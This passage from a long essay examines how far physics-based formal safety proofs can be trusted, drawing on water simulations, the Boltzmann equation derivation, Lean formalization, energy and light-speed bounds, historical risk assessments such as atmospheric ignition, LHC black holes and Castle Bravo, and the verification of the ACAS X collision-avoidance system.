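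Physicists can also add an effect that a functional leaves out. PBE, an older functional, greatly overestimates water's melting point. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Density Maximum of Water with Machine Learned Potentials*, brought the prediction closer to the real value by adding van der Waals forces, the weak attractions that act between all molecules. Coupled cluster theory, which does not rely on density functionals, is more accurate but takes much more computation. *Towards Routine Condensed Phase Simulations with Delta-Learned Coupled Cluster Accuracy* (2025) trains neural networks to simulate liquid water at this level of accuracy.

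The same studies also support Habryka. Real water has a density of 0.997 g/cm³, so the stricter calculations by O'Neill and colleagues moved most results further from the measured value. Some earlier studies reported excellent agreement with experiment when errors in the functional and the settings were partly cancelling each other. Agreement on one measured number is therefore weak evidence that the next prediction will be right.

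Experiments also guide the choice of functional. Hilpert and Kresse (2026), in *Accurate Thermophysical Properties of Water using Machine-Learned Potentials*, used RPBE-D3, which they describe as matching experiment reasonably well, and got a melting point of 11 °C with classical nuclei. They also showed how to test a network against the functional it was trained on. They took 5,000 snapshots from a simulation, recalculated their energies with the functional, and gave more weight to those that the functional makes more likely. In principle this removes the network's error, though not the functional's, and it works only if the network was already very close to the functional.

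As a harder test than the freezing point, Habryka imagined an educated person who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze, and doubted that this person could predict ice VII, a form of ice that appears at high pressure. *Water Phase Diagram from a General-Purpose Atomic Cluster Expansion Potential* (2026) calculates which form of ice is stable at each temperature and pressure, and the overall layout agrees well with experiment. But it wrongly predicts that ice III is never stable, and several of its melting temperatures are 20 to 30 degrees too high. The calculation also started from the known forms of ice, so it wasn't the blind prediction Habryka had in mind.

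Byrnes is right that physicists can usually find and reduce an error once they look for it, and nothing in these results suggests the underlying laws are wrong. Habryka's point matters more for a safety proof, because a verifier needs a bound on the error before anyone builds the device. If the bound comes from comparing similar calculations with experiments, the proof depends on those experiments and on the new case resembling the old ones.

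### From colliding spheres to a flowing gas

The best-proved steps on the ladder concern gases. In 1872 Ludwig Boltzmann published an equation for n(t, x, v), the density of molecules at place x with velocity v at time t:

(∂ₜ + v·∇ₓ) n = α Q(n, n)

The left side describes molecules coasting in straight lines. On the right, Q adds the molecules that collisions knock into velocity v and subtracts those knocked out of it, while α sets how often collisions happen. Q multiplies the densities of the two colliding molecules, which is correct only if the molecules are independent of each other, an assumption called molecular chaos.

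Boltzmann's equation assumes that particles are uncorrelated before they collide. This looks doubtful because collisions create correlations, and because Newton's laws work equally well backwards in time, while Boltzmann's equation makes entropy, a measure of disorder, increase. Oscar Lanford proved in 1975 that the equation nevertheless follows from Newton's laws for a thin gas of hard spheres, but only for a small fraction of the average time between one particle's collisions. *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* (Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) gives that average time as about a billionth of a second in ordinary air.

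In *Hilbert's Sixth Problem*, Deng, Hani and Ma (2025) extended this to any length of time for which Boltzmann's equation has a suitably smooth solution, building on their earlier proof for unbounded space. They then combined this result with existing theorems to derive the incompressible Navier–Stokes–Fourier equations, which describe slow flow with viscosity and heat conduction, and the compressible Euler equations, which describe flow without either. The title refers to David Hilbert's 1900 challenge to derive the laws of continuous matter from atoms. Deng received a Fields Medal in 2026, in part for this work.

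The proof divides time into short layers and tracks how far the spheres depart from independence. Correlations can build up through re-collisions, in which spheres that have already influenced each other meet again. Let ε now stand for a sphere's diameter as a fraction of the width of the box. Each additional re-collision multiplies the number of possible collision histories by a power of |log ε|, but it also requires the spheres to be aimed very precisely, which reduces the probability by a power of ε. When ε is small enough, the drop in probability outweighs the growth in the number of histories, so the total correlation stays small. Kenig (2026) explains in *On particles and waves* that the proof shows independence at the start persists in the limit, so molecular chaos at later times is a result of the theorem.

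The theorem has several conditions:

- The particles are hard spheres that obey Newton's laws and affect each other only on contact.
- The box has its opposite faces joined, so a sphere that leaves on one side returns on the other.
- At the start, the spheres are placed at random, independently except that they can't overlap. Their distribution is smooth, and very fast spheres are rare.
- In three dimensions, the number of spheres N grows without limit and ε shrinks to zero while Nε² stays equal to α. For the fluid equations α must then grow too, either afterwards or extremely slowly at the same time.
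- The fluid equations have a smooth solution, which excludes shock waves.

Real molecules are quantum objects that attract each other at a distance, so the theorem doesn't connect to the steps below it on the ladder. Bodineau and colleagues call the work a crucial advance, but say the problem for forces with unlimited range "remains fully open". They add that deriving fluid equations directly from particles at ordinary densities is "far from being understood".

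Gao (2025), in *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"*, accepts the mathematics but denies that it solves Hilbert's problem. The spheres fill a share of the box proportional to αε, which goes to zero, so the theorem describes an ever thinner gas and never a liquid. This objection is correct, because the molecules in liquid water fill more than a third of the space, and hard spheres, which don't attract each other, could never condense from a gas into a liquid. Gao also objects that molecular chaos breaks down in dense fluids, which undermines the use of Boltzmann's equation there. That is a good reason not to apply the theorem to liquids, but it isn't a flaw in the proof, because the proof's conditions already exclude such densities.

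### The theorem applied to a cubic metre of air

A verifier needs a bound for a particular box of gas with a finite number of molecules. Deng and colleagues do give one, of a sort. They prove that the difference between the true distribution and Boltzmann's, added up over all positions and velocities, is at most ε^θ, provided that

max(1, α) · max(1, A) · max(1, t) ≪ (log |log ε|)^½

Here t is the duration, and A limits how concentrated and uneven the gas can be. The sign ≪ means "much less than" and omits a constant whose value the paper doesn't give.

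In a cubic metre of air, a molecule's width is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the width of the box. The right side is then about 1.75, while α is about four million. The condition fails by a factor of more than two million, even without the hidden constant. Making the molecules smaller would hardly help, because the double logarithm grows very slowly. Raising the right side to 10 would require an ε with about 10⁴³ zeros after the decimal point.

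Thinning the air by a factor of four million would bring α down to 1. But each molecule would then collide only a few times while crossing the box, and a gas that thin doesn't flow like a fluid. Deng and colleagues say the condition seems hard to relax with their methods.

The exponent θ is a fixed positive number, also unspecified. Kenig reports a conjecture that θ can be almost 1 for single particles, which would make the error for air negligible. If θ were 0.01, the error bound would be about 0.8 and would rule out very little.

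The theorem is about a limit, so its value to mathematics doesn't depend on these numbers, but it is vacuous for a safety proof about a real gas. Engineers trust the fluid equations for air because well over a century of measurements agree with them.

### Molecular chaos and decoherence as axioms

Omohundro conceded much of this in his 2024 exchange with Dickson. He named two big leaps in physics that, as far as he knew, nobody could yet formally justify in general. One is molecular chaos, which Deng and colleagues have since proved for their idealized gas. The other is decoherence, in which contact with air, light or heat destroys the interference between the states that a quantum system combines. For anything large, this happens almost immediately, and the system then behaves as if it were in just one of those states, with ordinary probabilities.

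Omohundro proposed adding both assumptions to the formal model as axioms, as physicists do, because experiments support them extremely well. Cryptographers similarly assume that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and use that assumption to prove their systems secure. Omohundro admitted that his approach is risky against an adversary who can control matter finely enough to violate the axioms, but he thought such control unlikely.

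Physicists do have that kind of control in special settings. In 1950 Erwin Hahn used radio pulses to bring the spins of atomic nuclei back into step after they had apparently become disordered. Designers of quantum computers cool and shield their circuits to delay decoherence. Nobody knows how to do anything similar to a warm block of steel, so Omohundro's judgement seems reasonable for ordinary machines.

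The axioms need more careful wording than the proposal suggests. Newton's laws contradict an axiom that colliding molecules are always exactly independent. Molecules are correlated after a collision, and Newton's laws allow every velocity to be reversed, which would put those correlated molecules on course to collide. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, including that a dangerous design is safe, and an AI searching for a proof might find one of this kind first. Decoherence raises the same problem if the axioms include both the complete loss of interference and quantum equations that always hold.

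A consistent axiom would have to state which starting conditions it covers, for how long, and with what error. The theorem by Deng and colleagues has this form. For a liquid or a metal, somebody would have to estimate the numbers from experiments. Omohundro also wanted a rigorous way to state the probability that such an axiom is true, and thought philosophers had not yet laid the groundwork for one.

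### From equations to a frozen pipe

Engineers derive the fluid equations for liquid water differently from those for air. They start from the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, and assume that friction within the water is proportional to how fast it deforms. They then measure the water's density, viscosity and heat conductivity. They treat solids similarly, using measured stiffness and strength. These few measured values contain all the molecular detail that still matters.

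To prove that a pipe will survive a frost, an engineer needs to know how much water expands when it freezes. The measured densities give 9 per cent. The densities that Li and colleagues calculated give about 11 per cent with MB-pol, 7 with SCAN and 1 with revPBE0-D3. If the proof used the revPBE0-D3 figure, the pipe could burst even if the proof contained no logical errors.

A sensible engineer would use the measured value, and Omohundro expects them to. He describes engineering models as a mixture of inference from fundamental physics and experimental tests, with fewer tests where the physics is better understood. In *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* (2024), he planned a document to explain how the two fit together. On this account, engineers use physics to choose their equations and decide what to measure, and the proof depends on the measurements as well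 as the physics.

### Physics in Lean and the effect of AI provers

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Its main library, Mathlib, contains most of an undergraduate mathematics course and a lot of advanced material. Work on physics and chemistry in Lean is at a much earlier stage.

Tyler Josephson's group at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, formalized two standard theories of how gas molecules stick to surfaces, and had to state mathematical conditions that the original derivations had left out. The group later wrote a Lean program that calculates the energy of a simple molecular model, and proved properties of the calculation. The proofs are about exact real numbers, but the program uses rounded ones, so there is a small gap between what the group proved and what the computer does.

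The physicist Joseph Tooby-Smith started a shared library now called PhysLib. In 2026 he reported that formalizing a widely cited 2006 paper, on a theory with additional Higgs particles, had exposed an error that invalidates its main theorem. The error is a good reason to check derivations by computer. So far, though, most formalization work covers individual theories. A safety proof would also need theorems showing that one theory approximates another within a stated error.

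AI could now supply such theorems quickly. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, which was 17 million lines of Lean, as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A system that can do this might also derive the fluid equations for a dense liquid, replace the double logarithm with something usable, or prove upper and lower limits on the energy of ice. These are all mathematical problems, and assuming that any of them will stay unsolved for long would be rash.

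A proof found this way would still start from premises about the world. Lean accepts the premise that water expands by 1 per cent when it freezes as readily as the premise that it expands by 9 per cent, because it does not check either against actual water. The mathematician Jobst Heitzig made the general point in reply to Omohundro's request: "one can only ever prove anything about a formal model".

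Lean can list every axiom that a proof depends on, and the theorem has to state its other assumptions. That would make approximations legible in a stricter sense than Byrnes had in mind, because nobody could accidentally leave one out. An engineer could use the list to see which numbers to measure and how precisely. AI systems might eventually make many of those measurements with laboratory robots, but the results would still be premises in the proof, each with some chance of being wrong.

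## Safety limits that follow from general laws

Some physical laws apply directly to a whole machine, without the long series of approximations that leads from particles to materials. Conservation of energy holds for atoms, springs and thunderstorms, so an engineer can use it without first deriving how each part behaves. Omohundro gives the harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on a spring, as an example of a system that can be bounded without simulation.

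### A weight on a spring

Let x be the weight's displacement from its resting position, m its mass and k the stiffness of the spring. The weight obeys

m·x″ = −k·x

where x″ is its acceleration. Its energy has one part due to motion and one part stored in the spring:

E = ½m·v² + ½k·x²

Here v is the velocity. E changes at the rate v·(m·x″ + k·x), and the law of motion makes the bracket zero, so E stays constant. The first part of E can't be negative, so the second can't exceed E, and therefore

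|x| ≤ √(2E/k)

With a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre and an energy of 2 joules, the weight never gets more than 0.2 metres from its resting position. This limit holds indefinitely and doesn't depend on the mass or on where the weight starts. A tangle of weights and irregular springs may move chaotically, but no spring in it can ever hold more than the total energy.

The proof assumes that nothing outside pushes the weight. If somebody pushes a one-kilogram weight back and forth in time with its swing, with a peak force of one newton (about the weight of an apple), the swing widens by up to 5 centimetres every second and could reach 0.7 metres after ten seconds. Energy is still conserved, because the extra energy came from the person pushing. The proof wrongly treated the spring as isolated, which is a claim about its surroundings and so belongs to premise 4.

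An engineer can repair the bound by including the energy that could enter from outside. If the only outside source is a motor whose battery holds 6 joules, the total is 8 joules and the weight stays within 0.4 metres. The bound holds for every program that could run the motor, including one written by an adversary, which makes bounds of this kind attractive for AI safety.

But the engineer has to find every store of energy that the machine could release. By E = mc², a kilogram of anything contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. A bound that allowed for all of it would let the weight travel 42,000 kilometres, which is too loose to be useful. To tighten the bound, the engineer has to know that the steel won't burn and its nuclei won't fuse. Conservation of energy can't establish that, because it limits the total energy but doesn't determine which reactions can happen.

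### A reply within a microsecond

Nothing carries a signal faster than light, which travels about 300 metres in a microsecond. Suppose an inspector wants to check that a chip is still in a particular data centre. Her equipment sends it a random number, and the chip sends back an answer that depends on the number and on a secret key. If the answer arrives within one microsecond, the signals covered at most 300 metres there and back, so whatever answered is within 150 metres of her equipment. Any time spent computing the answer makes the true distance shorter. An error of ten nanoseconds in the inspector's clock changes the limit by only 1.5 metres.

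No amount of intelligence can make a distant chip answer sooner, but the inspector also relies on two assumptions unrelated to the speed of light. The number must be unpredictable, or a distant machine could send its answer early. The key must also be secret, because anyone who had copied it could leave a cheap device in the building to answer for a chip on another continent. Quantum key distribution, a way of sharing secret keys, similarly relies on the law that measuring a quantum system generally disturbs it.

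Bounds on energy and distance hold regardless of what happens inside the machine, as long as the engineer knows what can cross its boundary. They work well against harms that require a lot of energy, great speed or close contact, such as explosions and crashes. Many other harms require very little energy, often no more than a harmless action does. An email that tells a bank to empty an account takes about as much energy as a harmless one. A surgical robot may need less energy to cut a nerve than to drill through bone in the right place, and a DNA synthesizer can make part of a dangerous virus on the same power supply that it uses for a vaccine. Distance gives little protection against the theft of information, since a stolen password travelling at the speed of light reaches the other side of the world in less than a tenth of a second.

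### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Physicists have used general laws to argue that an experiment could not destroy the world. In 1942 Edward Teller told colleagues in the American atomic bomb project that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough for its nitrogen nuclei to fuse, which would release more heat and spread the reaction through the atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains that Hans Bethe, the project's head of theory, thought this very unlikely, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen fuses. The first test went ahead in July 1945 without such a measurement.

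Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a classified report the following year. They compared the energy that hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation, without trying to simulate the fireball. Electrons give off X-rays when they swerve past nuclei, and ordinary air is transparent to those X-rays, so the energy escapes. The physicists called the ratio of loss to gain the *safety factor*. If it is above 1 at every temperature, the air cools however hot the bomb has made it.

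Where they lacked data, they chose the most dangerous assumption. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei react every time they touch, and that each reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts, the yield of the most energetic reaction they thought likely. Even so, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The safety factor fell as the temperature rose, to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees, but an actual bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees. They estimated that the reaction would need a hot sphere of air at least 57 metres in radius to sustain itself. Heating the nuclei in that sphere to 100 billion degrees would take the energy of more than a thousand tonnes of plutonium, and the first bomb had used up about one kilogram. In a sphere that large, the radiation would also collide with hot electrons and carry away more energy.

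Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's summary, which concludes that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started". The three physicists wrote "likely" because they could not exclude some less simple way for the burning to spread. They also warned that a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres might still contaminate the whole world. They called for further work because the argument was complicated and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

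In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion of nitrogen, oxygen and similar nuclei. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed, which supported the report's conclusions. The check mattered because the size of a nucleus does not strictly limit how easily it reacts. Some nuclei capture slow neutrons as if they were thousands of times larger. Doubling the reaction rate would have eliminated a safety factor of 1.6.

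The report also left out a reaction that did happen, in which neutrons from nuclear explosions turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, bomb tests had roughly doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. The conversion uses up a neutron without producing another, so it could not have started a runaway reaction. The report's conclusion was correct, but it covered only ignition.

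### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up, some people feared it might create a microscopic black hole that would settle inside the Earth and consume it. General relativity implies that the collisions are far too weak to make one, but some speculative theories with extra dimensions of space would allow it. These theories lie outside the Core Theory, so nobody could rule out the danger with a proof from established laws.

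CERN's safety group began with observations instead. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) point out that a cosmic ray of 10¹⁷ electronvolts hitting a proton in the atmosphere makes a collision as energetic as the LHC's. From the measured rate, they calculate that over 3 × 10²² such particles have struck the Earth since it formed. The LHC's two largest detectors expected about 10¹⁷ collisions each, so the Earth has already survived the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes, and the Sun about a billion. This argument doesn't require knowing what the collisions produce.

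The comparison has a gap, though, because the two kinds of collision can send their products out at different speeds. The LHC's beams meet head-on, so anything they create may move slowly enough to stay in the Earth. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is nearly at rest, so the products keep moving at almost the speed of light. At that speed, a black hole with no electric charge would probably pass straight through the planet, so the Earth's survival doesn't show that a slow one would be harmless. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) close this gap with three arguments, each needed only if the previous one fails.

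The first is that the black holes would vanish after about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes give off radiation and shrink. No experiment has detected this radiation directly, but quantum mechanics also gives a more general reason to expect the decay. A heavy object decays into lighter ones unless a conservation law forbids it, and a black hole made from ordinary particles has no conserved property that ordinary particles couldn't carry away.

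Even if that is wrong and the black holes are stable, most would start with an electric charge, because they form from charged quarks. Electric forces would stop a charged black hole inside the Earth or, if it were heavier, inside the Sun. Cosmic rays would have put many there already, with no visible effect. A dangerous black hole would therefore have to lose its charge without decaying. Both processes depend on similar quantum principles, and Giddings and Mangano know of no consistent theory in which one happens without the other.

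They nevertheless suppose that stable, neutral black holes exist. In theories with extra dimensions, gravity is unusually strong at distances shorter than a crossover radius and ordinary beyond it. If that radius is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would grow so slowly that the solar system would reach the end of its natural life first. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even neutral black holes, but astronomers observe such stars that are at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every possible radius.

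The growth rates come from conservation laws and well-tested physics. To reach a dangerous size, a black hole has to pull in matter from much further away than its own radius, and at that distance its unknown interior makes no difference. Where they were uncertain, the two physicists assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in a star. Caution requires both assumptions, because faster growth is more dangerous for the Earth, while slower growth in stars would weaken the evidence from their survival.

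The rest of the argument comes from observation, because nobody can derive the age of a particular white dwarf or the number of cosmic rays from the Core Theory. The argument applies only up to a certain energy, so *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) reworks the problem for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy. The LHC began high-energy collisions in 2010, and experimenters have found no black holes.

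### The Castle Bravo test

On 1 March 1954 the United States set off a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15.

The fuel contained two kinds of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the nucleus splits and produces tritium, which fuses easily. The very fast neutrons from fusion also split lithium-7, which produces tritium and frees another neutron. The designers' calculation left out the tritium from lithium-7.

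The designers lacked a good measurement, but no law of physics had failed. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, found that physicists took little interest in how lithium reacts with such fast neutrons until 1953, probably because few laboratories could produce them. A paper published on the day of the test estimated the rate of one reaction that makes tritium from lithium-7 at about a seventh of the modern value.

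The physicists who studied atmospheric ignition had assumed that an unmeasured reaction was as dangerous as it could be, while the predicted yield for Bravo was a best estimate. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) show in *Castle Bravo*, a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, that the test's scientific staff had also asked the designers for a maximum yield, and that the answer allowed for 15 megatons. The staff used maximum yields to protect people and most probable yields to protect equipment. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, used an even higher figure to plan how far aircraft should be from the explosion. Kunkle and Ristvet think his caution may have saved lives.

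The limit on energy held, but people were still harmed. Fallout gave about 665 islanders excessive doses of radiation, and a member of a Japanese fishing crew died. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the extra yield made the fallout worse but did not cause it. A 7-megaton explosion later in the series produced a cloud of nearly the same height and width, so Bravo would have contaminated the islands even at its predicted yield. Planners had chosen not to evacuate them, partly because a 10-megaton test in 1952 had left surprisingly little measurable fallout. The important high-altitude winds were about 10 degrees off the forecast, within the normal error. To protect the islanders, the planners would have needed a bound on where the fallout could go.

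### The chance that the argument is wrong

Castle Bravo is one of the examples in a general warning about very small calculated risks. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. The full probability is

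P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion, but one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw. Suppose also that, if this argument is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The first term is then about 10⁻⁹ and the second is 10⁻⁶, so the real risk is about a thousand times the reported one. Reducing the calculated risk to 10⁻²⁰ would make almost no difference.

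A flaw rate of one in a thousand is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones do. The rate may be lower in physics, but papers can also contain serious errors that never lead to a retraction. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same criticism to Mangano, who spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which no human argument is reliable enough to support on its own.

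A formal safety proof is the extreme case, in which P(X | A) is zero and all the remaining risk is in the second term. The chance of an error in the world model, which Dalrymple and colleagues write as ε, is part of P(not A).

Ord and colleagues look for where an argument might fail by dividing it into a theory, which consists of general laws; a model, which applies those laws to a particular case; and a calculation, which derives a result from the model. An argument is sound only if all three are good enough for the purpose.

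| Case | Flaw or omission | Where it lay |
|---|---|---|
| Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth is 20 to 40 million years old | Nobody yet knew of radioactive heating | Theory |
| Atmospheric ignition, 1946 | Left out the reaction that makes carbon-14, which didn't affect the conclusion | Model |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Left out tritium from lithium-7 | Model |
| A Mars spacecraft lost in 1999 | One program used imperial units where another expected metric | Calculation |

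Kelvin also argued from general laws when he estimated the Earth's age by calculating how long a hot Earth would take to cool. In 1895, before the discovery of radioactivity, the physicist John Perry showed that the Earth could be billions of years old if heat moved more easily through its interior than Kelvin had assumed. Kelvin's error therefore came partly from his model of the Earth, and a better model could have revealed it without any new physics.

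In a safety proof based on physics, the theory corresponds to premises 1 and 2, and the model to premises 3 and 4. A program that checks every step of the proof removes almost all the risk of a calculation error. This is useful because a long argument has many steps where an error could occur. Ord and colleagues describe a safety analysis that put the risk of one kind of disaster at an earlier American collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had a one in ten thousand chance of a modelling or calculation error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, over a million times the reported risk.

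That collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the case for its safety. The case relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived cosmic rays, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, even if planets are often destroyed. A proof checker would not have caught this flaw, because it lay in what the evidence was taken to show. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for it and still put the risk below 10⁻¹² per year.

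Ord and colleagues calculate that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the chance of a flaw in the safety case is one in ten thousand, then the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it would be overly bold to assume so low a figure without an argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word. Their demand for an argument is fair, but 0.15 per cent does not seem hard to achieve. A mistake about white dwarfs, for instance, would not itself make a disaster likely, because extra dimensions of a suitable size would still have to exist and the black holes would have to be both stable and neutral.

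Ord and colleagues also explain that combining independent arguments reduces the doubt. If two independent arguments for safety each have a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. They praise Giddings and Mangano for combining several arguments in this way. The first two arguments work together better than independent ones would. The black holes decay if the quantum theory of black holes is right. If the theory is wrong in a way that stops the decay, they probably keep their charge as well, and then the survival of the Earth and the Sun shows that they are harmless. The evidence from stars also avoids the problem that Tegmark and Bostrom found, because astronomers would still be here to notice if black holes had destroyed the white dwarfs.

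But arguments that look separate may share a mistake. Two calculations of Bravo's yield could have agreed and both been wrong if both ignored lithium-7. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) points out that physicists from CERN itself wrote the LHC's safety review. Colleagues who share training and an interest in the result are more likely to overlook the same thing, though this doesn't show that the review is mistaken. *Probing the Improbable* recommends that different people repeat the calculations and that a separate team look for faults.

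An engineer can apply the same principle to the weight on the spring by adding a steel stop at 0.4 metres. The battery limits the energy, and the stop blocks the weight's path even if the engineer has overlooked another source of energy. But the stop has to withstand the impact, and nobody can calculate how strong it must be without some limit on the energy from the overlooked source.

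## Where verified machines get their physical models

Premise 4 is that a real device and its surroundings match the model. Engineers have already proved safety properties of aircraft systems, trains and robots, so one can check where each equation and number in their models came from. The aircraft system ACAS X is a good case because its proof concerns a real product and the researchers wrote down their assumptions.

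### A collision-avoidance system for aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X to prevent mid-air collisions between large aircraft. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X gives the pilot an advisory, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". Its designers aim to avoid near-collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. ACAS X chooses each advisory using a very large table of scores that the designers computed in advance.

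Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked out when an advisory is safe. They describe the motion with three equations:

r′ = −c  h′ = −v  v′ = a

Here r is the horizontal distance between the aircraft, c is the rate at which that distance shrinks, and h is the height of the other aircraft above the pilot's own. The pilot's aircraft climbs at speed v relative to the other one, with vertical acceleration a. Seen from above, both aircraft fly in straight lines at constant speed. The other aircraft also keeps a constant vertical speed.

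The model assumes that the pilot obeys advisories. For most of them, the pilot starts to respond within five seconds and then accelerates toward the advised rate at g/4 or more, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If ACAS X strengthens an advisory, the pilot responds within three seconds at g/3 or more. Before responding, the pilot may do anything that keeps the vertical acceleration within a limit, usually g/2.

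To check whether an advisory to climb is safe, the researchers find the lowest path that an obedient pilot could fly. On this path, the pilot first accelerates downward for the whole delay. From level flight, five seconds at g/2 would take the aircraft down about 200 feet and leave it descending at 80 feet per second. The pilot then accelerates upward at exactly g/4 until the aircraft reaches the advised rate, and holds that rate. Every other permitted path lies above this one. An aircraft below is therefore safe if it would avoid a near-collision with an aircraft on the lowest path.

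The researchers turned this reasoning into a formula. Using KeYmaera, the program that checked the surgical robot proof, they proved that no near-collision can happen as long as every advisory satisfies the formula. The proof holds however many times the advisory changes during an encounter. A separate proof reduces encounters at any horizontal angle to the head-on case.

### Advisories that fail the test

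The theorem describes safe advisories, but the table in ACAS X may contain unsafe ones. Jeannin and colleagues checked a 2014 version of the table on 4,461,600 head-on encounters, assuming the pilot responds immediately. The table's advisory did not satisfy the formula in 44,306 of them. In 11,524 of these, the aircraft were already too close for any advisory to help, but in the other 32,782, a different advisory would have been safe.

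One failure is easy to follow by hand. The other aircraft is 4,000 feet ahead and 600 feet higher, and the horizontal distance closes at 200 feet per second, so the two pass after 20 seconds. The pilot's aircraft is climbing at 33 feet per second while the other descends at 25. If neither changes course, the pilot's aircraft passes 560 feet above the other. The table's advisory is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys levels off after about four seconds, 68 feet higher than before, and the other aircraft passes 32 feet above.

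In practice, ACAS X might correct this advisory a few seconds later. Its designers let it begin with mild advice because pilots lose trust in a system that interrupts them too often. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), the same team therefore extended the theorem to advisories that are safe only if a suitable second one follows. They then checked all 648 billion situations in a later version of the table, using a computer cluster for about eight days. Depending on the assumed delays and accelerations, the table's advice failed the check in between 32 million and 899 million situations where a safe sequence of advisories existed.

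Some of those failures are false alarms, because the formula is stricter than necessary, but others look serious. In one, both aircraft are descending and the table's advisory is to keep descending. The other aircraft starts 300 feet higher but is descending at 3,000 feet per minute. The strongest advisory to descend requires only 2,500 feet per minute, so no later advisory to descend faster can keep the pilot's aircraft below the other one. An early advisory to climb would have worked. The team gave such cases to the ACAS X designers for further testing.

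Jeannin and colleagues call the eight-day check a test rather than a verification. It assumes that ACAS X has the exact position and speed of both aircraft, and it leaves out encounters with several aircraft at once. It also covers only the situations stored in the table, although the real system interpolates between them. Engineers study sensor errors and other details of real flight by simulating large numbers of encounters, some based on recorded flights. Simulations also revealed the "do not climb" problem, independently of the proof. Unlike simulations, which cover a finite number of cases, the theorem covers every encounter that fits its assumptions.

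### Where the numbers come from

| Part of the ACAS X model | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Near-collision zone | 500 feet by 100 feet | A definition that the designers adopted |
| Pilot's delay | 5 seconds, or 3 after a strengthened advisory | Earlier research for the ACAS X design |
| Pilot's acceleration | At least g/4, or g/3 after a strengthened advisory | Earlier research for the ACAS X design |
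| Limit on acceleration before the pilot responds | Usually g/2 | An assumption about normal flight |
| Advised rates of climb and descent | Up to 2,500 feet per minute | The ACAS X specification |

Nothing in the table comes from particle physics. The three equations hardly depend on physics, because they only define speed and acceleration and contain no masses, forces or air. Overturning the Core Theory would therefore not affect the proof. The proof does depend on how quickly the pilot responds, and it would not cover a pilot who took eight seconds.

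Pilots do not always follow the advisory. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, although both carried TCAS, the system that ACAS X was designed to replace. TCAS had told one crew to climb while an air traffic controller told them to descend, and they followed the controller. A proof that assumes pilots follow the advisory would not have applied to that flight.

Later researchers have relaxed some of the assumptions and reused the proof. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022), in *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, model the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft can make its own decisions. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how to carry the original proof over to an equivalent formula that is easier to compute. Software can check this equivalence, but researchers have to observe pilots to learn whether they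 respond within five seconds.

### Turning a proof into a monitor

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) gives the example of a file called bouncing-ball.kyx, which contains a verified model of a ball. Renaming the file car.kyx and rerunning the proof would not make any car safer. Engineers have to show that they built the right model and that the controller works within it. They can't use another model to show that the first is right, because the second would need its own justification.

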